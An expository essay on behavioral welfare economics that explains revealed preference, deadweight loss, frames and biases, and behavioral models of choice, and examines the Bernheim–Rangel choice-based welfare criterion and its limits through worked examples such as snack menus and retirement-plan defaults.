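# Separating bias from preference in behavioral welfare economics

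## How economists read welfare from choices

Behavioral welfare economics asks whether a policy leaves people better off when their choices are an imperfect guide to what is good for them. For well over half a century, most economists have judged well-being by what people choose. If Norma takes a salad when she could have had a sandwich, they infer that the salad is better for her. Behavioral economics, the study of how people actually decide, has since found that choices can depend on which option is already ticked on a form, whether the price tag includes the tax, or how far off the consequences are. Governments already act as though people sometimes choose badly. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) mentions consumer protection agencies, taxes on cigarettes and sugary drinks, and compulsory retirement saving. Judging such policies requires a way to distinguish choices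 that show what a person values from choices that show an error. Most proposals for doing this modify the older method of inferring well-being from choices.

### From choices to a utility function

The method of reading welfare from choices rests on revealed preference, an idea Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If someone picks x when y was also on offer, the choice reveals a preference for x over y. The analyst needs to know only which options the person had and which one they chose, not what they were thinking.

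A record of choices yields a ranking only if the choices are consistent. The basic requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference: someone who picks x while y is available should not, on another occasion, pick y and turn down x. *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, a set of lecture slides by Dean, illustrates consistent choice with three snacks. The middle column below gives his example, and the last column changes one entry.

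| Snacks on offer | Consistent chooser | Inconsistent chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffa Cakes, Kit Kat | Jaffa Cakes | Jaffa Cakes |
| Kit Kat, Lays | Kit Kat | Kit Kat |
| Jaffa Cakes, Lays | Jaffa Cakes | Jaffa Cakes |
| All three | Jaffa Cakes | Kit Kat |

An inconsistent chooser might pick Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat, but pick the Kit Kat when a bag of Lays is also available, even though she does not want the Lays. Economists therefore cannot infer from her choices which of the first two snacks she prefers.

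Dean splits the weak axiom into two conditions, α and β, that an experimenter can check. α requires that if a person chooses an option from a menu, she still chooses it when other options are removed. β covers ties. If she is willing to choose either of two options from a menu, and is still willing to choose one of them when more options are added, she must be willing to choose the other too. Choices from every possible menu satisfy α and β if and only if a utility function fits them, meaning that each option can be given a number so that she always chooses the highest number available.

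To sketch the proof, say that x ranks at least as high as y when she picks x from the pair. She picks something from every pair, so every pair has a ranking. Now suppose the rankings run in a circle, so that she picks x over y and y over z but rejects x when the alternative is z, and offer her all three. She cannot pick x, because α would then require her to pick x from the pair x and z. If she picks y, then α makes y acceptable next to x, so β makes x acceptable among the three, which contradicts the previous step. If she picks z, the same argument makes y acceptable among the three, which leads to the same contradiction. No choice is left, so a person who obeys α and β cannot have circular rankings. We can then assign the numbers by adding options one at a time. A new option gets the same number as any option it ties with, a number above or below all the others if it beats or loses to all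 of them, and otherwise a number halfway between its nearest neighbors.

These numbers show only the order in which the consistent chooser ranks the options. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, and so do 100,000, −1 and −2. Her choices therefore cannot show that she likes a Kit Kat twice as much as Lays.

Real records of choices are also incomplete, since ten snacks make more than a thousand possible menus and twenty make more than a million. The weak axiom is then too weak to guarantee that a utility function fits the choices. Suppose someone picks x over y, y over z and z over x, and is never observed choosing among all three. Her choices violate neither α nor β, but no utility function fits them, so the analyst has to rule out such cycles directly. For shopping data, the relevant result is Afriat's theorem of 1967. As *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski,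 Lanier and Quah, 2024) states it, purchases fit the maximization of a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if they contain no revealed preference cycle that includes a strict preference. The analyst can identify strict preferences from prices. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost less, she could have had the cheaper basket and something extra, so, as long as more is better, she must strictly prefer what she bought.

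All this is a test of consistency. A shopper who misreads the same label in the same way every week can pass it.

### Willingness to pay and deadweight loss

A ranking shows that Norma gains from a change but not how much, and most policies help some people and hurt others. Economists measure the size of gains by including money among the options. The most money she would give up for an item is her willingness to pay, and a demand curve plots these amounts across buyers. eCampusOntario's *4.1 Demand and Consumer Surplus* defines consumer surplus as what people would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. On a graph, it is the area under the demand curve and above the price.

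Suppose each buyer in a town wants at most one sandwich. Nobody buys at $10, and each dollar off the price brings in ten more buyers. A sandwich costs $4 to make and sells for $4, so 60 people buy one. The most eager buyer would have paid almost $10, and the least eager barely $4. Consumer surplus is the area of a triangle 60 sandwiches wide and $6 high, or $180.

Now the government adds a tax of $2, which raises the price to $6 and cuts sales to 40. Consumer surplus falls to half of 40 times $4, or $80, and the treasury collects another $80. The total falls from $180 to $160. The $20 difference is the deadweight loss, the total surplus lost because the tax changes what people buy. The 20 people who valued a sandwich at more than it cost to make but at less than $6 now go without, and the loss is the surplus they would have gained. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand* gives the formula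 as half the fall in quantity times the tax, which here is half of 20 times $2. A tax of $4 would cut sales by 40 and lose $80, so doubling the tax quadruples the loss.

In CORE Econ's example of a salt tax, production costs rise with output, so the price goes up by less than the tax and sellers bear part of it, but the formula for the deadweight loss triangle stays the same. The calculation treats a dollar of revenue as a dollar of benefit, which is reasonable only if the government spends the money on something useful.

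According to *Three Sides of Harberger Triangles*, economists very rarely estimated such losses before Arnold Harberger's papers. They now do so routinely, and the triangle is named after him. The method is appealing because an analyst who knows the tax and the drop in sales can calculate the loss in dollars without knowing why people like sandwiches. But the calculation uses the demand curve both to predict how many people will buy at each price and to measure what a sandwich is worth to each of them. Good sales data can confirm the predictions, while treating the curve as a measure of worth requires further assumptions.

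### Three premises, and a disturbance of each

Bernheim (2016) finds three premises behind standard welfare economics:

1. Each person is the best judge of their own well-being.
2. Coherent, stable preferences govern those judgments.
3. These preferences guide choice: when people choose, they seek to benefit themselves.

If all three premises hold, evidence about whether Norma would choose the salad can show whether she is better off with it. The premises do not define well-being. Philosophers have held that it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, in getting what one prefers, or in having things that are worth having whether or not one wants them. Bernheim and Taubinsky note that modern economics uses the second view, under which Norma decides for herself how much weight to give pleasure relative to, say, duty. Bernheim argues for deferring to her because it is her life and only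 she has direct access to how it feels.

A hidden tax casts doubt on the first premise. Suppose the menu board in the sandwich shop still reads $4, the till adds the $2 tax, and customers look only at the board. Sixty people buy and pay $6. The buyer who values the sandwich least values it at about $4, yet an analyst who takes her purchase at face value will credit her with a benefit of at least $6. She knows what she likes but has misjudged the price, so she is not the best judge of this purchase. Bernheim keeps the premise only for judgments that rest on a correct understanding of what the options lead to.

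Impatience is a problem for the second premise. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a task that takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. The person facing it counts anything that is not immediate at half its value. In advance, she values the effort at 2 and the benefit at 3, so she plans to do the task. When the day comes, she values the effort at 4 and the benefit still at 3, so she does not do it. Her plan and her conduct reveal opposite preferences, although nothing about the task has changed.

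Defaults pose a problem for the third premise. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed how new employees joined the retirement savings plan. Six months after hiring, between 25% and 43% of workers were in the plan if they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% if the company enrolled them unless they objected. Many workers who keep the default may be putting off the decision, in which case their enrollment status is weak evidence of what they want. Or they may have no settled view about how much to save, in which case the second premise fails instead. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that sensitivity to irrelevant context can reflect either problem, and enrollment figures alone cannot show which is responsible.

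### Decision utility, normative preference and frames

Because people's choices don't always serve their welfare, economists distinguish decision utility from normative preference. Decision utility is the function a person appears to maximize when choosing, so it reflects their errors too. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, use the term for the weight of an outcome in a decision and contrast it with experienced utility, the pleasure or pain the outcome brings. Normative preference is the ranking of outcomes used to judge a person's welfare. It need not be a ranking by pleasure, since people care about other things too. Beshears and colleagues describe a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate such stock as less risky than a diversified fund. Her decision utility ranks the stock first, but her normative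 preference probably doesn't if she wants a safe retirement.

A frame is a feature of the choice situation that can change what people choose but is assumed not to affect their welfare. Economists usually write decision utility as U(x, f), where x is the item chosen and f is the frame, and welfare as V(x), which does not depend on f. Bias in a given frame is then any difference between how U and V rank the options. In the sandwich shop, the frame is the price display. 20 of the 60 customers would rather keep their $6 when the board shows the full price, but act as if they would rather have the sandwich when the tax is hidden. V ranks the two options only one way, so at most one of these choices can agree with it.

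The analyst decides what belongs in the frame, f. Bernheim gives the example of Norman, who orders lunch a week ahead and may choose differently at 1 pm, when he has just eaten, than at 4 pm, when he is hungry. If Norman cares only about what he eats, the hour of ordering is a frame. If he also cares about what he orders and when, the two orders are different goods and he has not contradicted himself. But then his orders don't help someone who has to pick lunch for him, because Norman would not be ordering anything. Bernheim therefore recommends treating the conditions under which people choose as frames.

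The recommendation is largely practical, and it has a drawback when people care how a choice comes about. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine a woman who always splits a sum of money equally with a friend because she could not bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing. Her choices will never reveal that she fervently wishes somebody else would give her all the money.

When choices differ from one frame to another, the analyst can discard some of them or keep them all and accept that they conflict. A single ranking requires discarding some, because the choices behind it must together satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. Laibson (2010) illustrates the difficulty in a lecture slide about the 401(k), the standard American workplace savings plan. At a typical firm, after a year on the job, about 40% of employees participate if they must enroll themselves, 50% if they can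 enroll by ticking one box, 70% if they feel required to choose one way or the other, and 90% if they are enrolled unless they opt out. Laibson asks which of these is the normative preference.

An employer who wants to give workers whatever they choose still has to use one of the four procedures, and half the workforce answers differently under the last than under the first. Someone has to decide which answers count as evidence of what the workers value, and on what grounds.

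## Why a model that predicts choices does not settle what is good for the chooser

An analyst could try to decide which enrollment procedure shows what workers want by explaining why enrollment differs across the four procedures. She could suppose that workers have stable views about saving, but that something else, perhaps a habit of putting off paperwork, can keep them from acting on those views. If a model built on this assumption fits the enrollment figures under all four procedures, she can use it to infer the workers' views from the figures.

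Bernheim calls this approach behavioral revealed preference. It assumes that people have well-behaved preferences that help produce their choices, but not that they always pick the option they prefer. The analyst has to specify what people care about, whether their preferences conflict, and how preferences lead to choices. She then estimates the preferences and the errors together.

### Fiona's coin

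*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) illustrates the approach with an imaginary gambler, Fiona, who bets on a fair coin. Fiona commits the gambler's fallacy, thinking that tails is due after a run of heads.

The analyst first measures Fiona's belief that a coin will land tails. He will draw a number r between 0 and 1 at random, and she can then take either a bet that pays $1 with probability 1 − r if the coin lands tails, or one that pays $1 with probability r if it lands heads. Before he draws r, she must name the value at which she would switch from tails to heads. If she thinks tails has probability p, the tails bet wins with probability p(1 − r) and the heads bet with probability (1 − p)r. The tails bet is better whenever r is below p, so her switching point equals p. Fiona switches at 0.5 if she has seen no flips, at 0.55 after six heads and at 0.45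 after six tails.

Next, the analyst watches her choose between gambles that pay h dollars on heads and t dollars on tails. Before any flips, she picks the gamble with the higher value of 0.5√h + 0.5√t. After six heads she uses 0.45√h + 0.55√t, and after six tails she uses 0.55√h + 0.45√t. The weights match the beliefs that her bets revealed. The square root captures her attitude to risk, since it makes each extra dollar worth less to her than the last. Her friend Giles uses the same square root but keeps both weights at 0.5 whatever the earlier flips were.

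Suppose that after six heads both can choose between two gambles. The first pays $16 on heads and $25 on tails, and the second pays $25 on heads and $17 on tails. The second swaps the prizes and adds a dollar to the smaller one, so Giles takes it. Fiona values the second at about 4.52 and the first at 4.55, so she takes the first and gives up the extra dollar.

Measuring Fiona's beliefs separately also keeps an analyst from misreading her attitude to risk. By her formula, a prize of $100 on tails is worth a sure $25 to her before any flips, $30.25 after six heads and $20.25 after six tails. An analyst who assumes she knows the odds must conclude that her attitude to risk changes with the previous flips. If he allows for her beliefs, a single utility function explains all three values.

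This works only if a dollar is worth the same to Fiona however the coin lands. She might just enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads, in which case the analyst can't infer her beliefs from her bets. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a taste "wacky" and point out that the gambler's fallacy also helps to interpret other choices. Suppose that after six heads Fiona asks for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, and after six tails she asks for the reverse. The fallacy implies that she prefers blueberries, because she asks for them on the outcome she thinks is more likely. The analyst couldn't tell which fruit she prefers if she just liked betting on changes. Because the coin's true odds are known, the analyst can also classify a belief of 0.55 as an error without knowing what Fiona wants.

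### What a shopper noticed

An analyst can sometimes recover preferences without such a benchmark. The shopper who picks Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat, but picks the Kit Kat when Lays are also available, may have a stable ranking of the snacks if she doesn't always notice everything on the shelf. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study people who choose the best of the options they notice. They add the restriction that removing an option someone has not noticed does not change which other options she notices. Someone who reads only the first page of search results satisfies this, because deleting an item from the second page leaves the first page as it was.

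When the Lays are taken away, the shopper switches from the Kit Kat to the Jaffa Cakes. If she had never noticed the Lays, she would have considered the same snacks as before and made the same choice, so she must have noticed them. Since she still took the Kit Kat, she prefers it to Lays. The same reasoning applies whenever removing an unchosen option changes the choice.

Her choices do not show whether she prefers Jaffa Cakes to a Kit Kat. Jaffa Cakes may be her favorite, but she overlooks them when all three snacks are there. Or the Kit Kat may be her favorite, but she overlooks it when only Jaffa Cakes are next to it. Masatlioglu and colleagues infer a preference only when every ranking that fits the choices agrees on it. Their method cannot identify any preferences of a shopper whose choices are entirely consistent, because she may have noticed everything or only the snack she picked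 each time.

Choices can refute this model, since the preferences inferred from them might form a cycle. But the model is hard to refute when there are few options. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) report in *Limited attention and models of choice* that it can explain any pattern of choices among three options and more than a third of the patterns among four.

### One model, three opinions

Even a model that predicts every choice may leave the welfare question open. Bernheim imagines economists who agree that each option has two scores, s and u, and that people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u clears a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and there are three options:

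| Option | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 1 |

If A and B are on offer, both clear the threshold for u, and people choose A because its s is higher. Norman thinks that u is utility and s is salience, or how much an option stands out. On his reading, people choose the most salient option that is good enough, so they would have been better off with B. Norma thinks that s is utility and u is salience. On her reading, people choose the best of the options they notice, so A was the right choice. Felicity thinks that s and u are both things people want and struggle to reconcile. If she is right, the model alone does not determine which option is better.

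Adding C to the menu does not settle whether Norman or Norma is right. People still choose A, as the model predicts. Norman explains that C is not good enough, while Norma explains that C is the best of the three but people don't notice it. Ordinary revealed preference would not settle it either. These people choose A over B and C, and B over C, so they pass the consistency test with the ranking A, B, C, which matches neither Norman's welfare ranking (B, A, C) nor Norma's (C, A, B).

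The general argument has four premises:

1. A behavioral model combines preferences with a process that turns them into choices.
2. Choices can test only the combination.
3. Different combinations can predict the same choices from every menu.
4. Some of these combinations disagree about which options are better for the person.

Even a complete record of a person's choices may not show which options are better for her. Someone who always takes the worst option on one ranking behaves exactly like someone who always takes the best option on the reverse ranking. Everyone dismisses the first description, but nothing in the choices rules it out. Once an analyst assumes a particular decision process, the choices may be compatible with only one set of preferences, so inverting the model seems to reveal them. But it reveals them only if the assumed process is literally true. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*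 (Bernheim, 2008) raises this objection to treating a successful fit as a welfare result. Passing more tests does not favor one theory over a rival that passes all the same tests, so the analyst needs some other reason to believe in one process rather than another.

### Different models, same choices

Norman and Norma use the same model but disagree about what its parts mean. Other disputes involve models that describe different mental processes. Carpentiere and Petralia prove that three such models explain exactly the same sets of choices. In the first, people weigh an option's utility against the effort of resisting the most tempting item on the menu. In the second, they use the most conspicuous item as the standard for judging the rest. In the third, they choose the best item they notice, and removing an item can change what they notice only if it was the worst on the menu or the best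 they had noticed.

All three models can explain why a shopper switches to Jaffa Cakes when the Lays disappear. The Lays were the most tempting snack, the most conspicuous, or the one she likes least, according to the model used. Carpentiere and Petralia also show that at least one ranking of the options is always compatible with all three models, so the same snack can be best under all of them.

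The temptation and attention models predict the same choices but can have different policy implications. Suppose the shop stops selling Lays. In the temptation model, the shopper is better off, since she no longer has to resist them. In the attention model, she may be worse off, because if the Kit Kat is her favorite and she notices it only when Lays are there too, she will now miss it. We could not tell which of these has happened from any record of what she picks from each menu.

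Some rival models are easier to separate. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anesthetic, and would commit to that now if she could, but asks for the anesthetic once she is in labor. She may have failed to imagine how bad the pain would be. This would be projection bias, in which people underestimate how much a change in their state will change what they want, and her later choice would be the better guide to her welfare. Or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out a good plan, in which case her earlier choice would be the better guide. The two theories lead to opposite conclusions about her welfare, but they also make different predictions about other behavior.

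For example, suppose people bet today on what they will order at a future meal. Those who are hungry now bet on an entree, and those who aren't hungry bet on an appetizer, but what they order depends only on how hungry they are at the meal. Projection bias predicts this pattern, but weak self-control doesn't, because the meal a person would like to hold herself to shouldn't depend on how hungry she is today.

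*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, by Kőszegi and Rabin, cites a similar result from a 2002 experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues. Long-term heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Those satiated at the time offered significantly less than those deprived, although the future situation was the same for both.

### What the extra evidence has to assume

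The heroin experiment shows that the addicts' valuations depended on their current state, but not which valuation is correct. To recover preferences in such cases, Kőszegi and Rabin need to assume that for each state there is some condition in which people understand what they want in that state. For hunger, they assume this condition is hunger itself. They concede that a person may judge impulsive purchases better when the impulse is absent, and someone could say the same about craving.

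Other kinds of evidence require assumptions too:

- **Bets.** An investor who owns stocks may bet on a crash because that is when she would need the money, even if she doesn't expect one.
- **Eye movements.** Norma would gain support if people looked mostly at options with a high u. But she would have to assume that they had overlooked the other options, and had not glanced at them and rejected them.
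- **Reports of well-being.** Norman would gain support if these followed u and not s, provided that the reports measure utility. Bernheim expects them to be correlated with both, because attractive options tend to stand out.
- **Second thoughts.** Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked laboratory subjects which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then let them reconsider choices that broke those rules. Many revised them. To treat the revised choices as the better guide, an analyst must assume that reconsidering brought the subjects closer to what they value.

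Kőszegi and Rabin reply that standard welfare economics has the same problem. They give an extreme version of the example of the woman who always splits her money with a friend. Suppose someone always chooses cake over a painful death. Her choices don't rule out that she would be happiest if another person imposed the death on her. Asking her to choose whether to have the choice doesn't settle the matter, because she still has a way to avoid death. Economists dismiss this possibility because it is absurd. Kőszegi and Rabin want them to use the same common sense about mistakes, and to prefer theories that are psychologically plausible and apply in many settings.

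This is a good reply in Fiona's case, where the alternative is a peculiar taste for betting against streaks. It helps less with s and u, because people both settle for whatever is good enough and overlook things, so common sense favors neither Norman nor Norma.

Bernheim suggests also checking whether the person's choices reveal the supposed preference in some setting. If an economist claims that a man who never orders salad really prefers it but avoids it out of habit, and no setting can be found in which he picks it, Bernheim would doubt that the preference exists. Attributing Fiona's bets to the gambler's fallacy passes this check, because she bets sensibly when she has seen no flips.

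Bernheim concludes that behavioral revealed preference amounts to selecting the choices free of distortion and applying ordinary revealed preference to them, which works only if the selected choices are consistent. He thinks this requirement leads analysts to make claims about the mind that their evidence can't support. The method he developed with Antonio Rangel doesn't require this consistency.

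## The Bernheim–Rangel criterion

Suppose a woman will pay up to $3 for a mug when the shop describes it one way and up to $5 when the shop describes it differently. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) lets an analyst keep both figures, whereas an analyst who needs her to have a single preference must decide which is wrong. She would pay $3 under either description but never more than $5, so the analyst can conclude that the mug is worth between $3 and $5 to her without knowing why the description matters.

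### Menus, frames and choices

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a generalized choice situation, which is a pair (X, f) of a menu X and a frame f. The menu contains everything the person could get, given the information available to her. Its items can range from a snack to a plan for a lifetime's spending. The frame might be when she chooses, the order of a list, or a number someone has just mentioned.

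The choice correspondence, C, gives the items she is willing to choose in each situation. C(X, f) can contain several items if she would be happy with any of them. It may change with the frame while the menu stays the same, and it may violate the consistency conditions α and β even within one frame. C is defined the same way whether preferences, habits or rules of thumb produce the choices.

The welfare-relevant domain is the set of situations that the analyst accepts as evidence of what the individual values. Bernheim and Rangel assume that every finite menu appears in this domain with at least one frame, and that the individual chooses something in every situation.

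Within the domain, the unambiguous choice relation P* ranks x above y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available. She doesn't have to choose x every time, since she may choose a third item. If she sometimes chooses x with y available and sometimes chooses y with x available, P* ranks neither above the other, and the comparison is normatively ambiguous. If her choices are consistent and frames make no difference, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

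### Why the ranking has no cycles

P* is never circular, however erratic the choices behind it. This matters because an adviser who followed a circular ranking could recommend trading a for b, b for c and c for a, and call every trade an improvement. Suppose P* did contain a cycle, with x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃ and so on up to xₙ P* x₁, and the chooser faced a menu of exactly these n items. She couldn't choose x₂, because x₁ is available, or x₃, because x₂ is available. The same reasoning rules out every later item, and xₙ rules out x₁. She would have nothing to choose, which contradicts our assumption that she chooses something in every situation.

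This guarantee would be lost under a slightly weaker test that ranks x above y if she sometimes chooses x and rejects y, and never does the reverse. Suppose she picks a over b, b over c and c over a, but is happy with any of the three when all are available. The weaker test ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a. P* ranks none of them above another, because she is willing to choose each one when the other two are available.

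P* does not have to be transitive, however. Bernheim and Rangel give an example with three options, which could be pieces of fruit:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Apple, banana | Apple |
| Banana, cherries | Banana |
| Apple, cherries | Cherries |
| All three | Apple |

She never chooses the banana when the apple is available, so the apple ranks above the banana. She also never chooses cherries when the banana is available, so the banana ranks above cherries. But she chooses cherries when offered only those and the apple, and the apple when offered all three, so P* doesn't rank the apple against cherries.

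If the bottom row were missing, the three pairs would form a cycle. The proof rules out a cycle only because the domain includes the menu of all three options. An analyst who has never seen her choose from that menu has to predict what she would choose, so working out P* may require more data than he has, or a model that predicts choices well.

An item can be a welfare optimum on a menu, meaning that nothing else there ranks above it, even if a person never picks it from that menu. Suppose a shopper always takes strawberry jam when there is just one other flavor, but buys nothing when there are thirty flavors. Buying nothing is an optimum on the long menu because she chose it. Strawberry jam is also an optimum there, because for each alternative there is some menu on which she took strawberry instead. Bernheim and Rangel think a reasonable person could defend either option, and that we can't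 use her choices to decide between them.

### The most that choices can support

P* never contradicts a choice in the domain. If she chooses y from a menu in some accepted frame, P* ranks nothing on that menu above y. A relation that ranks nothing also has this property, but it is useless. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* ranks more pairs than any other relation with this property.

P* includes every ranking in any other relation that never overrules a choice. To see why, suppose Q is such a relation and ranks x above y, but P* doesn't. Then in some accepted situation x was available and she chose y. Q implies that she could have done better from that menu, which overrules her choice and contradicts the assumption about Q. An analyst who wants to rank more pairs than P* does must therefore either overrule an accepted choice or stop accepting it.

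By 2016, Bernheim had a second argument for P*. He asks for a welfare relation that satisfies three requirements:

1. It has no cycles.
2. If she never chooses y when x is available, x ranks above y.
3. If she chooses an item in an accepted situation, nothing on that menu ranks above it.

Only P* satisfies all of these requirements. The second forces the relation to include everything in P*, and the third stops it from including anything more. Bernheim defends the third by arguing that the analyst has already removed every choice identifiable as a mistake, and so has no basis for calling another choice a mistake. Someone who suspects a mistake but can't show it will find this requirement too strict.

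P* has a simpler description when every menu can occur in every frame and the person maximizes a decision utility U(x, f) within each frame. Then x P* y exactly when U(x, f) > U(y, f) in every frame, which amounts to a unanimity rule across frames. Economists sometimes apply a unanimity rule to several "selves" inside one person, but P* gives the same answer without assuming that such selves exist.

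### Welfare bounds

Economists use two related measures of what a change is worth to a person. The compensating variation is the payment that would make up for the change once it has happened, and it is negative if the change is a gain. The equivalent variation is the payment that would be as good or as bad for the person as the change. Each is normally a single number, but under P* each becomes a pair of bounds.

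Suppose the shop gives the woman the mug in exchange for c dollars. If c is less than 3, she would accept the exchange in every frame, so it makes her better off. If c is more than 5, she would refuse it in every frame, so it makes her worse off. If c is between 3 and 5, her answer depends on the frame. Measured by compensating variation, the mug is therefore worth between $3 and $5 to her.

To find the equivalent variation, we offer her m dollars instead of the mug. She takes the mug in every frame if m is less than 3, and the money in every frame if m is more than 5. The bounds are the same because we assumed that an extra dollar is worth the same to her however much she has. Without that assumption, the two measures can differ, as they do in standard economics.

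Bernheim generalizes the calculation to a policy that moves someone from goods x₀ and money y₀ to goods x₁ and money y₁. If she acts as if she maximizes y + U(x, f), the policy's value to her in frame f is

(y₁ − y₀) + U(x₁, f) − U(x₀, f).

The lower bound is the smallest value of this expression across the accepted frames, and the upper bound is the largest. The policy is worth having if it costs less than the lower bound and not worth having if it costs more than the upper bound. A program that supplied mugs at $2.50 each would pass, and one that supplied them at $6 would fail. At $4, her choices wouldn't determine whether the program is worth having.

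The same reasoning puts bounds on consumer surplus. Suppose a woman buys four coffees a week at $2 each, and two a week after the price rises to $4. She spends $8 either way, so she loses only the two coffees. Suppose her ordinary demand curve values those two at $6, the standard figure, while across all the accepted frames their value ranges from $4.50 to $9. Then a payment of more than $9 a week certainly makes up for the price rise, and one of less than $4.50 certainly doesn't. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the bounds converge on the standard figure as frames affect choices less, so economists can safely ignore frames when they hardly affect choices.

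Suppose, however, that a policy changes only the frame, as when an employer changes a default. The worker has the same menu before and after, so her choices under the old and new defaults are both optima on that menu. As long as the analyst accepts the choices made under both defaults, the change cannot count as a clear gain or a clear loss.

### More than one person

An arrangement is weakly Pareto optimal if no feasible alternative is better for everyone. Bernheim and Rangel replace "better" with P*, calling an arrangement a generalized Pareto optimum if there is no feasible alternative that everyone unambiguously chooses over it. Such an optimum always exists, but ambiguity usually adds more of them. When two people divide two goods, the efficient divisions typically form a line between the two divisions that give one person everything. If one person's choices depend on the frame, the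 line widens into a band.

This definition lets them extend the theorem that competitive markets are efficient to people with almost any pattern of choice. Suppose everyone would unambiguously choose some feasible alternative over the market outcome. Nobody could have afforded her part of it, because if she could, it would have been on her menu and she would not have chosen what she did. At market prices, the alternative is therefore worth more than what people actually bought. To supply it, at least one firm would have to produce something more profitable than it did, which is impossible if firms already maximize profit.

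The theorem assumes that the analyst accepts every choice as evidence of welfare. No purchase can then count as an error, so the theorem doesn't show that markets protect people from their own errors. If the analyst rejects some choices, such as those customers make when the posted price leaves out a tax added at the till, a competitive market may be inefficient by his standard. Bernheim and Rangel describe this inefficiency as a new class of market failure.

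### Deleting choices from the domain

P* ranks x above y when she never chose y in any situation in the domain where x was available. Removing situations can eliminate such choices but not add them, so a smaller domain keeps every ranking from the larger one and may add others.

Suppose the woman offered $5 for the mug only because the description led her to think it was silver. If the analyst deletes that choice and only the $3 offer remains, the mug is worth exactly $3 to her. Bernheim and Rangel recommend deleting choices in which the person misunderstood the options, and they accept evidence of the misunderstanding from psychology and neuroscience.

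Bernheim and Rangel are skeptical of two other ways to resolve a conflict between frames. One is to ask the person which frame she would rather choose in. But her answer is itself a choice made in some frame, and adding it to the domain can only make P* rank fewer pairs. It would settle the conflict only if the analyst also deleted the choice she made in the frame she rejected, and he would need a reason to trust her choice of frame more than her choice of mug. If he asked her which of those to trust, her answer would be another choice made in a frame, and the same problem would arise.

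The other option is to follow the choice she makes most often and ignore the exceptions. But an analyst can invent as many variations on a frame as he likes, so it is unclear what to count. The unusual frame may also be the best one, if it is the only one that presents the options clearly.

### Is the ranking too incomplete to guide policy?

A single contrary choice in one accepted frame removes a ranking, and there are many frames. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if the domain covered every conceivable situation, choices might offer almost no guidance. Bernheim replies that the gaps in P* reflect the limits of what we know, and that an honest analyst should report them. An analyst who wants a more definite answer should look for evidence that some of the choices are mistaken.

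He also points out that a policy question may have a clear answer even when many comparisons are ambiguous. For example, a valuation of $3 to $5 is precise enough to justify buying the mug at $2.50. In his study of retirement plans, he found surprisingly little ambiguity about the best default.

This is a good reply when the analyst can measure the stakes in money and the cost falls outside the bounds. It helps less with the employer in Laibson's example, where at least half the workers would be in the savings plan under one enrollment procedure and out of it under another. For these workers, P* does not rank being in the plan against being out of it. The employer still has to pick a procedure, so he needs either a measure of the stakes or a reason to discount one set of choices.

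### Is an unnoticed option a rejected one?

If people overlook options, P* can get a ranking wrong, which is worse than leaving options unranked. For example, suppose a shopper picks Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat but switches to the Kit Kat when Lays are also available. She never chooses Lays when Jaffa Cakes are available, so P* ranks Jaffa Cakes above Lays. But if she doesn't always notice everything on the shelf, she may prefer Lays and overlook them when only Jaffa Cakes are next to them. The attention model of Masatlioglu and colleagues allows for this and leaves Jaffa Cakes and Lays unranked.

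Economists who take such cases seriously tend to want a model of how people choose before they draw conclusions about welfare. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) contrast "model-less" and model-based approaches for a policy maker who observes inconsistent choices. They argue for the model-based approach but acknowledge that it has problems too.

Bernheim had already answered a version of this objection in 2008. He argued that good evidence for a model of how someone chooses will usually also justify deleting the choices that are unreliable according to that model. Suppose we know that a man with well-behaved preferences settles for something good enough when he has more than two options. If we keep only his choices from pairs, P* will give the right ranking. In 2016 Bernheim added that deleting choices requires less knowledge than building a model.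 If people favor whatever comes first on a long list but not when they choose between two options, we can discard their choices from long lists without knowing exactly how they read them.

The reply works for the man because his choices from pairs are sound. The shopper may overlook Lays even in a pair, so keeping only choices from pairs would leave the false ranking in place. It would also give up the guarantee against cycles, as Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge, because the proof relies on the larger menus.

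To correct the ranking of Jaffa Cakes and Lays, we would have to find out what the shopper noticed, perhaps by tracking her eyes or asking her afterwards what was on the shelf. With the attention model, we can infer some of this from her choices alone, but only if the model describes her correctly. Bernheim's method relies on the outside evidence instead. Without either, we would count the Lays as rejected under P* even though she didn't notice them.

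### Who decides what counts as a frame?

The framework depends on separating frames from outcomes, but choices alone don't determine how to separate them. If every detail of a decision were part of the outcome, no two decisions would offer the same outcomes. Choices would then never conflict, but we couldn't use them to compare anything.

Bernheim and Rangel treat a condition as part of the frame if it changes when a planner chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if somebody else picks it, so its color is part of the outcome. In the example of Norman's lunch order, his hunger when lunch arrives is part of the outcome, while his hunger when he orders is part of the frame.

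The test identifies which choices a planner can use, but not what the person cares about. In the earlier example, a woman splits money equally with her friend only to avoid responsibility for leaving the friend with nothing. She never chooses to keep it all, so P* ranks the equal split above having all the money, although she would love somebody else to give her all of it. Treating her responsibility for the outcome as part of the frame therefore produces an unambiguous but incorrect ranking.

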